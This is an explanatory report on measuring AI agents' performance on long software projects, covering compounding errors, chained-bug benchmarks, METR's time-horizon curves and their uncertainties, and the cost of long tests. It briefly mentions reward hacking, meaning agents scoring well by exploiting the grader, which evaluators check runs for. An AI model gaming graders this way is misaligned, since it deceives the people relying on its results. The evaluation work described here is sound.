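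If an agent fails long projects more often than accumulated small errors predict, the extra failures could have several causes. Earlier edits may have damaged the code, a long record of past actions may have distracted the agent, or it may have lost track of the goal. The tests of separate stages may also have been too easy, because a prepared starting point can reveal where the problem lies and the agent may get more time in total. Peng and colleagues therefore recommend rerunning the project and changing one thing, such as clearing the history or repairing the code.

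In the 40-to-400-hour software projects of Desai and colleagues, agents passed none of the 71 runs in which they compressed their history, compared with 8.9% of the others. Compression may have caused failures by discarding important information, or agents may have needed it mainly in runs that were already going badly.

Measuring the residual also takes many runs. With 50 attempts at each repair and 50 at the whole project, Peng and colleagues' approximate formula gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.5 to 2.3 around the residual of 1.41, so the agent's true shortfall could be anywhere from less than twofold to nearly tenfold. About nine-tenths of the variance comes from the attempts at the whole project, because only about five of the 50 succeed.

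### Agents working on their own earlier code

Jin, Tung and colleagues (2026) made a comparison of this kind with real software in *ChainSWE*. They assembled 100 chains from 304 bugs in the histories of 54 Python projects. The bugs in each chain are in the order they arose, and their fixes overlap in the files, functions or classes they change. Seven AI models attempted every bug under several conditions. In the clean condition, the code already contained the project's own fixes for the earlier bugs. In the inherited condition, the agent started each bug with a fresh conversation but worked on the code left by its own earlier attempts. Average accuracy per bug fell from 58.9% in the clean condition to 36.5% in the inherited one.

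The results for GPT-5.5 on chains of three bugs show where the loss occurs:

| Starting code | First bug | Second bug | Third bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the project's own earlier fixes | 61.2% | 70.4% | 75.9% |
| Contains GPT-5.5's own earlier changes | 62.5% | 40.5% | 28.2% |

Later bugs were no harder in themselves, since GPT-5.5 did better on them when it started from clean code and worse only when it started from its own earlier work.

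In the simplest agent setup, agents failed on second or third bugs 663 times, and in 318 of those cases the same AI model had fixed the bug when it started from clean code. Some of those 318 failures must be bad luck, because an agent can fix a bug on one attempt and miss it on the next. When Jin and colleagues could trace a failure to a single shared file, the earlier mistake was an omission about nine times in ten. In one chain, the original fix changed five files, but the agent changed only the two named in the bug report. The agent's later fix was correct but failed a test because it relied on the missing code. A human programmer might also have stopped at two files, so the agent was not obviously careless.

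The share of whole chains in which the agent fixed every bug, by contrast, fell only from 20.0% to 17.0%. The 20.0% counts chains in which separate attempts from clean code all succeeded, so it is close to the prediction that Peng and colleagues ask for. Using it as the prediction gives a residual of ln(20.0/17.0), or about 0.16, far below the 1.41 in the invented example.

Both results make sense if most of the harm comes after a failed fix. An agent that fails one bug has already failed the chain, so further failures lower its accuracy per bug but not its whole-chain score. In these short chains, accumulated errors account for nearly all the failures to fix every bug, and inherited faults account for much of the lost partial progress. However, a chain of three bugs is much shorter than a long project. Jin and colleagues also kept only chains in which another AI model, Qwen3.7-Max, could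 fix more than half the bugs from clean code, so the figures don't show how agents would do on an ordinary stream of bugs.

*SWE-Milestone* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested longer sequences. It divided parts of the histories of seven open-source projects into 98 milestones, with 9 to 23 per project, each a coherent piece of development. The agent keeps working on the same codebase and receives each new milestone after finishing the ones that milestone depends on. The score rewards making new features work and penalises breaking old ones.

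Agents scored above 80% when each milestone started from correct code. The best score in continuous work was 38.03%, from Claude Opus 4.6, and no agent fully completed more than 13.4% of the milestones. The largest drop was on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93.2% on separate milestones and 21.1% in continuous work.

The agents kept adding working features at a nearly steady rate, but they broke more and more of what already worked. Part of the drop in score may come from counting the same fault repeatedly, since one early mistake can cause test failures in many later milestones even if the later work is no harder. The number of turns the agents needed is better evidence that the work itself changed. During much of the first half of a project, they used fewer turns than when they did the same milestones separately, with a median ratio of about 0.83,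 because they already knew the code. The ratio rose late in the project as they spent more effort on debugging. Continuous work seems to have helped the agents until the faults built up.

Newer models do better at continuous work, but they have not consistently narrowed the gap. Between versions 4.5 and 4.6, Claude Sonnet's score in Deng and colleagues' test rose from 15% to 30% and Claude Opus's from 26% to 36%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored slightly lower than Gemini 3 Pro. In ChainSWE, which covers some later models, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was on average 39% lower when it built on its own earlier changes than when it started from clean code, and Opus 4.5's was 37% lower. GPT-5.5 had the smallest loss of any configuration, 29%, when it kept its full record of work on each bug, but it lost 44% when it passed its edits to a helper model instead. Neither study covers models from the second half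 of 2026, so the gap could be smaller now.

### Mistakes in the agent's history

An agent also works from a record of its earlier steps, and mistakes in that record might cause new ones. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task that requires no planning. The AI model gets a list of common words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. At every turn it receives one word, looks up the number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. But the main group of models had to answer without reasoning first, and even the best of them had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake.

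To find out why, the researchers replaced the models' past answers with invented histories that contained a chosen share of errors, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start even when the history was entirely correct, so length alone reduced their accuracy somewhat. The largest models were nearly perfect with a correct history. All of them became less accurate as the share of errors rose. Because the histories had the same length and format, the errors must have made the later steps harder.

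Models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Current agents generally use such models, so this effect probably matters less than it did. Similarly, when Jin and colleagues let agents in ChainSWE keep their conversations from one bug to the next, average accuracy was 36.9%, compared with 36.5% with fresh conversations. GPT-5.5 improved more, from 42.2% to 46.8%. For most of the models, the difficulty came from the code they inherited, and keeping the earlier conversations made little difference.

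A model can do worse on the same steps when they are part of a longer task, which accumulated errors alone don't explain. Zhao gave the reasoning model Qwen3-8B chains of simple calculations, each using the previous result. Each chain had a short version with 24 steps and a long version with the same 24 steps followed by 24 more. In eight attempts at each version of 100 chains, the model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts at the short version and 573 of 800 at the long one. In a follow-up experiment, most of the effect came from the longer lists of numbers in the instructions. Asking for more answers had little effect by itself, although it mattered more for a second model, gpt-oss-20b.

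These calculations are very different from a software project, but they contradict the half-life model's assumption that the first hour of a ten-hour task is as easy as a one-hour task. Zhao also found that Qwen3-8B's error rate returned to that of a short task when the model received steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct result of step 24. In real work, someone would first have to check that the intermediate result was correct.

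### Noticing and repairing mistakes

The estimate p^n can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. It treats every mistake as final, but people routinely notice and fix mistakes days later. If the agent in the four-repair example later caught and corrected half of its failed repairs, its success rate per repair would rise from 80% to 90%, and its chance of completing all four would rise from 41% to 66%. This includes only corrections made after the agent has moved on, since a separate test of a stage already includes those made during it.

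The human curve in METR's data fits this explanation. People succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant failure rate would predict about 6% success at 12 hours, but their actual success rate was above 20%. Ord suggests that people may be better than agents at correcting earlier failures, but notes that pooling people of different ability would produce a similar curve.

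When an agent broke a test, Deng and colleagues tracked that test through the rest of the project. Agents later repaired some of these failures, but inherited failures made up a growing share of the total as the work went on. The best results came from agents that ran tests moderately often, and the worst from agents that kept rewriting the same files without testing them. These are only correlations, but testing plausibly helps agents find faults they would otherwise leave unrepaired.

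In ChainSWE, a few configurations completed slightly more chains on their own code than from clean code. GPT-5.5 with summarised histories completed 25 of 100 chains on its own code and 23 from clean code. Jin and colleagues think a correct earlier fix can leave useful context for the next one. This is plausible, but a difference of two chains could easily be chance.

A small residual can result from large effects that offset each other. If inherited faults lower an agent's success and later repairs raise it by the same amount, the residual is zero. The 0.16 from ChainSWE could have arisen this way. Sinha and colleagues' whole-task measure has a different limitation, because it counts any slip as a failure even if the agent later corrects it.

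### When short tests and arithmetic are enough

If long projects failed only through accumulated small errors, testers could measure the success rate on each stage and multiply the rates, without running whole projects. The measurements would have to be precise, because errors in the measured rates also compound. An agent with 99% success per stage has a 37% chance of completing 100 stages, and one with 98% has a 13% chance. Measuring a 99% rate to within a standard error of half a percentage point takes about 400 attempts, which is practical if each attempt is short. Testers would also have to know the stages in advance, which is impossible when working out the stages is part of the project.

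If earlier work makes later work harder, tests from a clean start will overstate what an agent can do. The size of the overstatement depends on the mistakes the agent tends to make, and testers can collect a realistic set of those only by letting it work. They could save half-finished projects and start many shorter tests from them, much as ChainSWE's inherited condition does, but an agent would first have to do the earlier half. Testing recovery also requires long runs, because an agent may discover an early fault only when later work depends on it.

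Multiplying the success rates for each stage from a clean start gave a figure close to the actual success rate for a chain of three related bugs. This method would probably be less accurate for the longer sequences of SWE-Milestone, given how much effort went into debugging near the end, but nobody has published the comparison. Testers could make it with a modest number of whole runs if they chose projects with a middling predicted success rate. Very long projects are less informative because practically every run would fail whether or not later stages get harder. An agent with 90% success per stage has about a 0.003% chance of completing 100 stages even if no stage gets harder. For such projects, testers would have to record how far each run got and compare its success at each stage with success at the same stage from a clean start.

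## The time horizon as a substitute for long projects

METR's time horizon offers a way to estimate how agents would perform on projects so long that practically every run would fail. METR gives agents tasks of many lengths, most no longer than a working day, and fits a curve relating success to length. The curve extends past the longest task, so it also predicts success rates for month-long projects that nobody has run. If those predictions were reliable, testers would not need to build such projects.

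### From timed tasks to a curve

The first step is to time people doing the tasks. For the original study, Kwa and colleagues collected more than 800 timed attempts, totalling 2,529 hours. The tasks included picking the shell script out of four file names (three seconds), working out from examples how to convert data from one format to another (56 minutes), and making a program for testing trading strategies run about 30 times faster (eight hours). Only successful attempts count towards a task's length, and 286 of the 558 attempts on tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench succeeded.

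METR next chooses a harness for the agent using a small set of practice tasks, then gives the agent six to eight separate attempts at every task in the main set. A program marks each attempt as a success or failure. Staff then check suspicious runs for reward hacking, which means getting a good score by exploiting the grader instead of doing the work.

METR summarises the results with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that falls from 1 towards 0 as tasks get longer:

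success on a task of length t = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β).

Here h is the agent's 50% time horizon, because the formula gives one half when t equals h, and β sets how steeply the probability of success falls as t increases. The fitted values of h and β are those that make the observed successes and failures most probable, with less weight on each task from a large family of similar ones. Only the ratio of t to h matters, so going from one hour to two changes the odds of success by the same factor as going from ten hours to twenty. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

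A hypothetical agent that completes half of eight-hour tasks and 80% of one-hour tasks has a β of 2/3, and every eightfold increase in task length multiplies its odds of failure by four. The curve predicts that it will complete 25% of 40-hour projects and 12% of 160-hour projects, even if the longest task in the test took 30 hours.

Other curves can pass through the same two points. The one that Ord adopted in 2026, in which the failure rate falls as a task goes on, does so when k is about 0.55. The two then diverge:

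| Task length | Logistic curve | Ord's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 80% | 80% |
| 8 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 30 hours | 29% | 24% |
| 40 hours | 25% | 19% |
| 160 hours | 12% | 3% |

The two curves' predictions differ by a factor of four at 160 hours, but by only five percentage points at 30 hours. Measuring a success rate of about 27% with a standard error of 2.5 points takes roughly 300 independent attempts, and repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) found that an agent's attempts at a given task all succeeded or all failed 83% of the time. METR's kind of curve would have predicted about 60% if the attempts had been independent. Testers would therefore need hundreds of different 30-hour tasks to choose between the curves.

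The data doesn't settle the choice of curve either. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) tested both types of curve on task families left out of the fitting, and the two predicted the results about equally well. An eight-hour horizon estimated from tasks of up to 30 hours is a measurement with some error, but an estimated success rate for month-long projects depends mostly on which curve the analyst picked.

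### The measurements since 2025

Kwa and colleagues measured 12 leading AI models released between 2019 and 2025 and found that the 50% horizon had doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter but had grown at almost the same rate. If the trend continued, the 50% horizon would pass a month of work, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

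The researchers also read a sample of failed runs to see what had changed. In 12 of 31 runs, GPT-4 repeated an action that had already failed, while the later model o1 did so in only two of 32. o1 most often failed by giving up too early, which happened in 16 runs. These counts are small, and o1 was failing at harder tasks, but getting better at adapting to mistakes should matter more as projects get longer.

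METR soon needed longer tasks. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), the tasks behind the first estimates had mostly taken contractors eight hours or less. In January 2026, METR moved to a new suite, Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks instead of 170. It kept the 66 tasks that take seconds, expanded the HCAST portion from 97 to 157 and cut RE-Bench from seven problems to five. No task in the new suite takes more than 30 hours, so METR mostly added tasks within the existing range of lengths.

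Results from the new suite suggested faster growth. *METR Time Horizons*, an online commentary on the results, puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, or roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with 3.3-fold for a seven-month doubling. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR employee recalls making forecasts for 2026 when the longest measured horizon was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5. The long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by the end of the year. In February, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, with a corrected estimate of 11 hours 59 minutes, and the employee soon called those forecasts "much too conservative".

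By then METR was describing Time Horizon 1.1 as "nearly saturated". A test is saturated when the best systems solve so much of it that it no longer separates them. On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable on these tasks.

METR was also using other evidence to judge the strongest models. In September it examined Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and concluded that the model was a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results. METR (2026) based this mainly on a single task, Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, and on information from Anthropic. The conclusion may well be right, but the evidence is much narrower than a suite of 228 tasks would provide, and part of it came from the model's developer.

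METR's update of November 20, 2026 adds more open-ended tasks and tasks with far longer estimated human times than the old ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The article also reports that AI models remain weaker at work that calls for judgment. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The same account gives a doubling time of 3.6 months.

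| AI model | When METR published the result | 50% time horizon | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | March 2025 | 2 seconds | Kwa and colleagues |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours | *I underestimated AI capabilities again* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 hours 59 minutes, as corrected in March | METR |
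| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | About a working week | Faisal |

The last two rows come from different task suites, so the increase between them doesn't give a reliable growth rate. If a 40-hour horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would reach 167 hours in about seven and a half months, around the middle of 2027. That is a year before the earliest date in the range Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025. The horizon would still be for the kinds of tasks METR uses, and METR would need tasks long enough to measure it.

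### Why estimates loosen at the long end

Suppose two agents have horizons of 16 and 40 hours, and both have the same slope as the invented agent above. On 30-hour tasks, the longest in Time Horizon 1.1, the first would succeed 40% of the time and the second 55%. With ten such tasks, the standard error on each figure would be about 16 points, so testers could easily rank the two agents in the wrong order. Shorter tasks help to tell them apart, but only if the fitted curve correctly describes how success changes with task length.

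Oddly, a model's 50% horizon can fall when its results improve. METR altered the record of Claude Opus 4.6 so that the model passed every attempt at every task under 15 minutes, which is better than it really did. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, while its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours. The logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very easy tasks, so a few careless failures there make the fitted slope shallower, which raises the predicted success rate on long tasks. Removing those failures made the curve steeper.

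METR fitted about a dozen kinds of curve to the same results. Reasonable choices of curve changed the estimated 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 by a factor of about 1.5 and its 80% horizon by a factor of about two. The estimates for most other models changed less, because their horizons lay further inside the range of task lengths.

The choice of tasks matters even more. METR's published intervals often extend by a factor of two in each direction, mainly because a different set of tasks would have produced a different estimate. When METR used only the tasks it had kept private, its estimate of Opus 4.6's 50% horizon dropped by 40%, to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from removing RE-Bench, whose five problems are public. Opus 4.6 did exceptionally well on them, apparently because it is good at optimisation problems in general.

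Critics had already noticed that some parts of the curve rested on few tasks. *How to game the METR plot*, a 2025 essay by a writer using the name shash42, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's result in the two-to-four-hour range came from only six tasks, most from cybersecurity contests. Because public descriptions of the HCAST tasks show which subjects they cover, a company could raise its model's horizon by training it on cybersecurity contests, without making it better at long work in general.

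METR's later comparison of public and private tasks partly addresses this concern. Most models' 50% horizons changed by only 5 to 10% without the public tasks, and Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of them. So there is little sign that models had memorised the test. But if a company trained its models heavily on similar contests, they would do better on the private tasks too, and the comparison could not reveal that. Only a wider mix of tasks at each length would reduce that risk.

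Many of the task lengths are also uncertain. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR lacked enough valid human times for 29% of the tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used an expert's estimate instead. After comparing such estimates with timed attempts, METR concluded that 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length. A task estimated at 16 hours might therefore take four hours or 64. Single timed attempts are only somewhat more accurate, with 80% falling within a factor of three.

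Errors in estimating task length don't cancel out among the longest tasks. Some tasks rank there because they are long and others because somebody overestimated them, so the highest estimates are too high on average. An agent that completes an overestimated task gets credit for more work than it did, which tends to inflate the time horizons of the strongest agents.

METR estimated the effect in two ways. First, it treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, which lowered recent 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Second, it added random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to what they would be with no error. This lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes. The extrapolation is very uncertain, and METR could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from 0 to 60%.

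The November 2026 suite extends the range of task lengths, which should make a horizon of a working week much easier to estimate than with the old tasks. But if the new lengths are mostly estimates, as Newsroom America suggests, their errors will matter more for the longest tasks, because nobody will have timed enough people on those tasks to correct them.

### Checks on the scale and the trend

Even if task times were measured perfectly, equal steps in hours might not be equal steps in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian tested this on METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. They replaced METR's straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of human time with a spline, a curve that bends to fit the data. They also borrowed from item response theory, the statistics behind many school exams, which jointly estimates how difficult the questions are and how able the test-takers are.

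They found that tasks taking humans 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, but that outside that range difficulty rises roughly in line with the logarithm of human time. A model whose horizon grows from three minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, although both increases are tenfold. The new curves predicted results for unseen task families better than METR's approach on all 12 measures.

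This corrects past measurements more than current ones. Most of the improvement was for GPT-4-era models, with horizons between two and 15 minutes. The old and new curves nearly coincide for the strongest models in the data. The finding matters for long projects because difficulty could flatten out again beyond the tested range. If 100-hour projects were hardly harder for AI than 30-hour ones, a small improvement in agents could greatly lengthen the horizon. If they were much harder, the horizon could stop growing even as agents kept improving. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that newly built, longer tasks will continue the old pattern.

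Lewis argues that every measure of AI capability has this problem. To say that one advance was larger than another, researchers need a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as each degree Celsius always means the same change in temperature. Neither test scores nor time horizons provide one. On this view, a straight line on METR's graph shows that the time horizon grows exponentially, but not that capability does.

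Nguyen and Fithian offer some support for using the graph just to rank agents. Their method also gives each model an ability score that doesn't refer to hours. After rescaling, these scores match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (an R² of 0.996, where 1 would be a perfect match), and more closely than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizon estimates do. METR's figures may therefore be a good summary of each model's ability on this suite, even where the hours are wrong. But someone deciding whether to hand over a 40-hour project needs the hours to be right.

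The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more robust than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), recalculated the trend while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error as large as the usual difference between one person and another would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise the horizons by 28 to 47%, whereas most of METR's corrections for recent models would lower them.

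The doubling time is less sensitive to error than the horizons themselves because many errors affect all models alike. If every task takes people twice as long as METR estimates, every horizon doubles but the doubling time stays the same. Similarly, Kwa and colleagues (2025) were more confident in the slope of the trend than in any one model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises the estimates for all models together.

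An error that grows with task length would distort the measured speed of progress. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks. Suppose it had, and that the times for one-hour tasks were correct but a typical professional would need 16 hours for a task recorded as eight. An agent that went from one hour to eight in a year would seem to have doubled its horizon three times, or once every four months. Measured against the typical professional, it would have gone from one hour to 16, which is four doublings, or one every three months. The recorded times would then understate how fast the agent improved. METR has the data to check this, and ErnestScribbler has asked for it.

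### Other fields and other workers

Much of the argument about METR's graph is about what other people infer from it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how the graph often circulates with the suggestion that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, objects that extrapolated horizons are many times longer than the ones OpenAI and Google report from their own work. METR itself says that an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, because its tasks come from a few technical fields, it compares agents with people new to the project, and most jobs involve other people and results that a program cannot score. With these limits, the horizon measures something much narrower than the ability to do a job.

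METR's tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. When METR looked at other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. If an agent's horizons in two fields differed by two orders of magnitude, it could have a 40-hour horizon in one and a 24-minute horizon in the other, making it ready for week-long projects in the first but unreliable at half-hour tasks in the second. To support a claim that an agent is general, evaluators would need to measure its horizon in each field and give the most weight to the shortest.

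In some fields a time horizon may hardly make sense, because the method requires the time a task takes humans to predict AI success reasonably well. Nguyen and Fithian cite two cases in which it doesn't. METR found only a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and Mertens and colleagues (2026) found that human time predicted AI success poorly across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. If an agent fails some five-minute tasks and completes some five-hour ones with little pattern, researchers can still calculate a 50% horizon, but it won't help anyone decide which work to give the agent.

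Results can differ within software too. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis on SWE-bench Verified, a widely used test in which agents fix problems in open-source programs. The horizon there doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for models from 2024. The likely reason is that the test's makers estimated how long each repair would take someone who already knew the code. These estimates may greatly understate the time a newcomer needs for the easier repairs, which would make progress look faster than it was.

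Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task is novel or the environment changes while the agent works. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR has since found that agents' results also drop substantially when graders judge the whole result instead of relying on a program. An agent's horizon for messy work is therefore probably shorter than its published horizon, even in software, but it may be growing about as fast.

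The comparison with newcomers may be the most important qualification for multi-day projects. METR tested agents on a small set of real problems from its own code. Contractors had taken 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers on these problems. The agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

If the ratio between contractors' and maintainers' times held more widely, an agent with a 40-hour horizon would have an even chance of completing work that takes an experienced insider between two and eight hours. The ratio comes from one organisation's code and would surely be smaller for work that needs little background knowledge. It would also shrink as a newcomer learned the project, so it may overstate the difference on a job lasting months. But a company choosing between an agent and its own staff for a project will usually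 be comparing the agent with insiders, who might need only a day for a project within the agent's week-long horizon.

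## The cost of building and running long projects

An employer would learn more from trials on month-long projects than from a curve fitted to shorter tasks, but such trials are expensive. Testers must pay to write each project and its grader, time people working on it, run agents, and replace projects after agents solve them or the solutions leak into training data. The table below shows the costs for a hypothetical set of 50 projects, each of which takes a skilled person 40 hours.

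| Cost | Assumptions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Writing projects and graders | 100 hours per project at $100 an hour | $500,000 |
| Timing people | Three people per project, 40 hours each, at $100 an hour | $600,000 |
| Running agents | Ten agents, three attempts per project, $250 per attempt | $375,000 |
| Replacing projects | A third of the projects each year, at the writing and timing costs above | $367,000 a year |

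The set costs about $1.5 million before anyone replaces a project. The estimate of $12,000 per project for timing is probably too low because it leaves out failed attempts. Only about half of the attempts succeeded when Kwa and colleagues timed METR's longer tasks. At that rate, three successes per project would cost nearly $1.2 million in total if failed attempts took as long as successful ones.

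### Writing projects and timing people

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost $8,000 or more. At that minimum rate, the 2,529 hours of human attempts used for METR's original time horizons would have cost about $126,000. The 50 invented projects need 6,000 hours.

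Recruiting people may be a bigger obstacle than money. Lee doubts that METR could find many experienced programmers for tasks lasting several weeks, because a lot of them would have to quit their jobs. Those who are free for a month may also be unusual, which would make them a poor baseline.

Testers can avoid both the cost and the recruiting problem by estimating the times, as METR often does, but they lose accuracy.

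The work of writing a project is harder to reduce. Eleven people wrote the 20 software projects in SWE-Marathon, the test by Desai and colleagues. For each project, the author supplied a starting environment, a hidden grader and a complete human-written solution, which shows that the project is possible. Unless the author can adapt existing software, they have to do the whole project themselves to produce that solution.

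Reviewers then had strong agents attempt each candidate project, typically three times, and read the logs. Ambiguous instructions or missing software can make an agent fail, and reviewers can't easily spot these faults by reading the description of a project this long. The reviewers also had another agent look for ways to cheat. Even in the final runs, 141 of the 746 failed attempts that Desai and colleagues examined had crashed before the agent took a step.

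### Rebuilding existing programs in MirrorCode

Epoch AI and METR reduced the work of writing projects by using existing software. Epoch AI's *MirrorCode* describes their test, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The 25 programs range from small Unix utilities to programming language interpreters.

The agent can run the original program on any input and see the output. It also gets the documentation, some example tests and a tool for checking its work against them, but no internet access. Each program has hundreds or thousands of tests, and Epoch AI hides about a third of them from the agent. The agent solves the task only if its new program prints exactly what the original prints on every test. The grader is cheap to build because the original program supplies the right answer for any input.

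Claude Opus 4.7 rebuilt gotree, a toolkit for analysing evolutionary trees, in 14 hours for $251. The original has about 16,000 lines of code and more than 40 commands, and Epoch AI estimates that an engineer without AI help would need 2 to 17 weeks to rebuild it. Strictly speaking, the agent failed, because even the best rebuilt versions passed 2,000 of 2,001 tests, failing on an edge case in a rarely used command.

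The human time is also a guess. Tom Adamczewski, one of MirrorCode's developers, said on Epoch AI's podcast that the team had no data on how long people take, and called his estimate for another program of about 16,000 lines "extremely speculative". Timing three people on gotree at $100 an hour would cost between $24,000 and $204,000, roughly 100 to 800 times as much as the agent's run.

The Decoder's *An AI model programmed nonstop for 19 days* reports that when the test came out in June 2026, Opus 4.7 solved 56% of tasks, GPT-5.5 solved 44% and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview solved 32%. All the models reliably rebuilt the small programs, but none passed every test on any of the largest. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released stronger models, which would probably do better.

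The results look more impressive if one successful run per program is enough. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 466*, quotes the developers' finding that 17 of the 25 programs had at least one perfect run and four more had a run that passed over 99% of the tests. Opus 4.7 rebuilt pkl, a configuration language from Apple whose original has 61,000 lines of code. Agents did worst on ruff, a tool that checks and formats Python code.

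One attempt at a very large program ran for 19 days without human help and cost $2,600. It apparently did not produce a complete solution, since no model fully solved any of the largest programs. Epoch AI now limits each attempt on its public leaderboard to seven days and 10 billion tokens, so a 19-day run would exceed the time limit.

A drawback of reusing public software is that the models have probably seen the original code in training. Epoch AI screened the programs for signs of memorisation. Agents rebuilt several programs that showed no such signs and failed on some that did, so memorisation is unlikely to explain most of the results, although it may have helped the agents.

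A reader commenting on Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) raised a different objection, that most of these programs are collections of separate functions which an agent can write one at a time. If so, they involve a lot of work but only short chains of dependent steps. Epoch AI stresses that the agent has to devise a structure for the whole program, since it has no source code to translate piece by piece. Both points can be true of a toolkit with 40 commands, whose commands need a common design even though a fault in one may not affect the others.

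### Running costs and spending caps

An agent's bill can grow much faster than the number of steps it takes. At every step the harness sends the model the record of the earlier steps again. If each step adds m tokens to the record, n steps send about

m × n² ÷ 2

tokens in total. With 1,000 new tokens per step, 100 steps send about 5 million tokens and 1,000 steps send about 500 million, so ten times as many steps mean 100 times as many tokens. Harnesses can limit this growth by summarising old history, and AI companies usually charge less for repeated text.

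In the runs of Desai and colleagues, the models wrote only about 0.5% of all tokens, and most of the rest was repeated history. The median run used 7.6 million tokens, but the mean was 27.2 million and the largest run used 877 million, which makes costs hard to predict. Some runs cost hundreds of dollars, and a full round of testing cost tens of thousands.

Cost also depends on the harness. GPT-5.5 used a median of 0.4 million tokens per run in a simple open-source harness and 4.8 million in OpenAI's Codex. Newer models aren't reliably cheaper. The Decoder reports that on MirrorCode, GPT-5.5 cost three times as much as GPT-5 on the same tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 cost a third as much as Opus 4.1.

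Testers often control these costs by capping how much an agent can spend. According to Epoch AI, many software tests stop at around $1 to $10 per task, even for work that would take a person weeks. If Opus 4.7 spent money at a steady rate on gotree, a $10 cap would have stopped it after about 33 minutes of its 14 hours. The tests would then have recorded a failure without showing whether the agent could have done the project with a larger budget.

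A spending cap can also create a false decline in success with length. Suppose an agent could complete 60% of projects of any length, and its cost rose in proportion to the human time they take. The gotree run cost between $0.37 and $3.14 per hour of estimated human work. At those rates, a $10 cap would cover projects only up to a limit of between 3 and 27 hours. The agent would score 60% on projects within the limit and zero on longer ones, so a curve fitted to these results would give a time horizon determined by the testers' budget.

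*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on five existing tests with compute budgets 10 to 1,000 times the usual ones. The models could also submit answers repeatedly, and in one condition they were told whether each answer was right. On several tests, including one of hard mathematics problems and one of command-line tasks, scores kept rising well past the usual budget. Newer models generally gained more from the larger budgets, so a test with a fixed low budget can increasingly understate progress.

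McFadyen and colleagues recommend publishing how success varies with the amount of computing an agent uses. For long projects this seems clearly better than a single score, because a curve still rising at the computing limit shows that the testers stopped too early.

Time limits have a similar effect and can also penalise a model for running on slow servers. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave agents three hours per task to limit costs, and 42% of successes came after the first hour. Tencent's Hunyuan hy4 came fourth of 15 models but would have come ninth with a one-hour limit. It solved tasks in relatively few steps, a median of 58, but each step took 141 seconds, compared with 23 for the fastest model. The leader, GPT-6 Astra, would have lost only two of its 36 timed successes under the one-hour limit.

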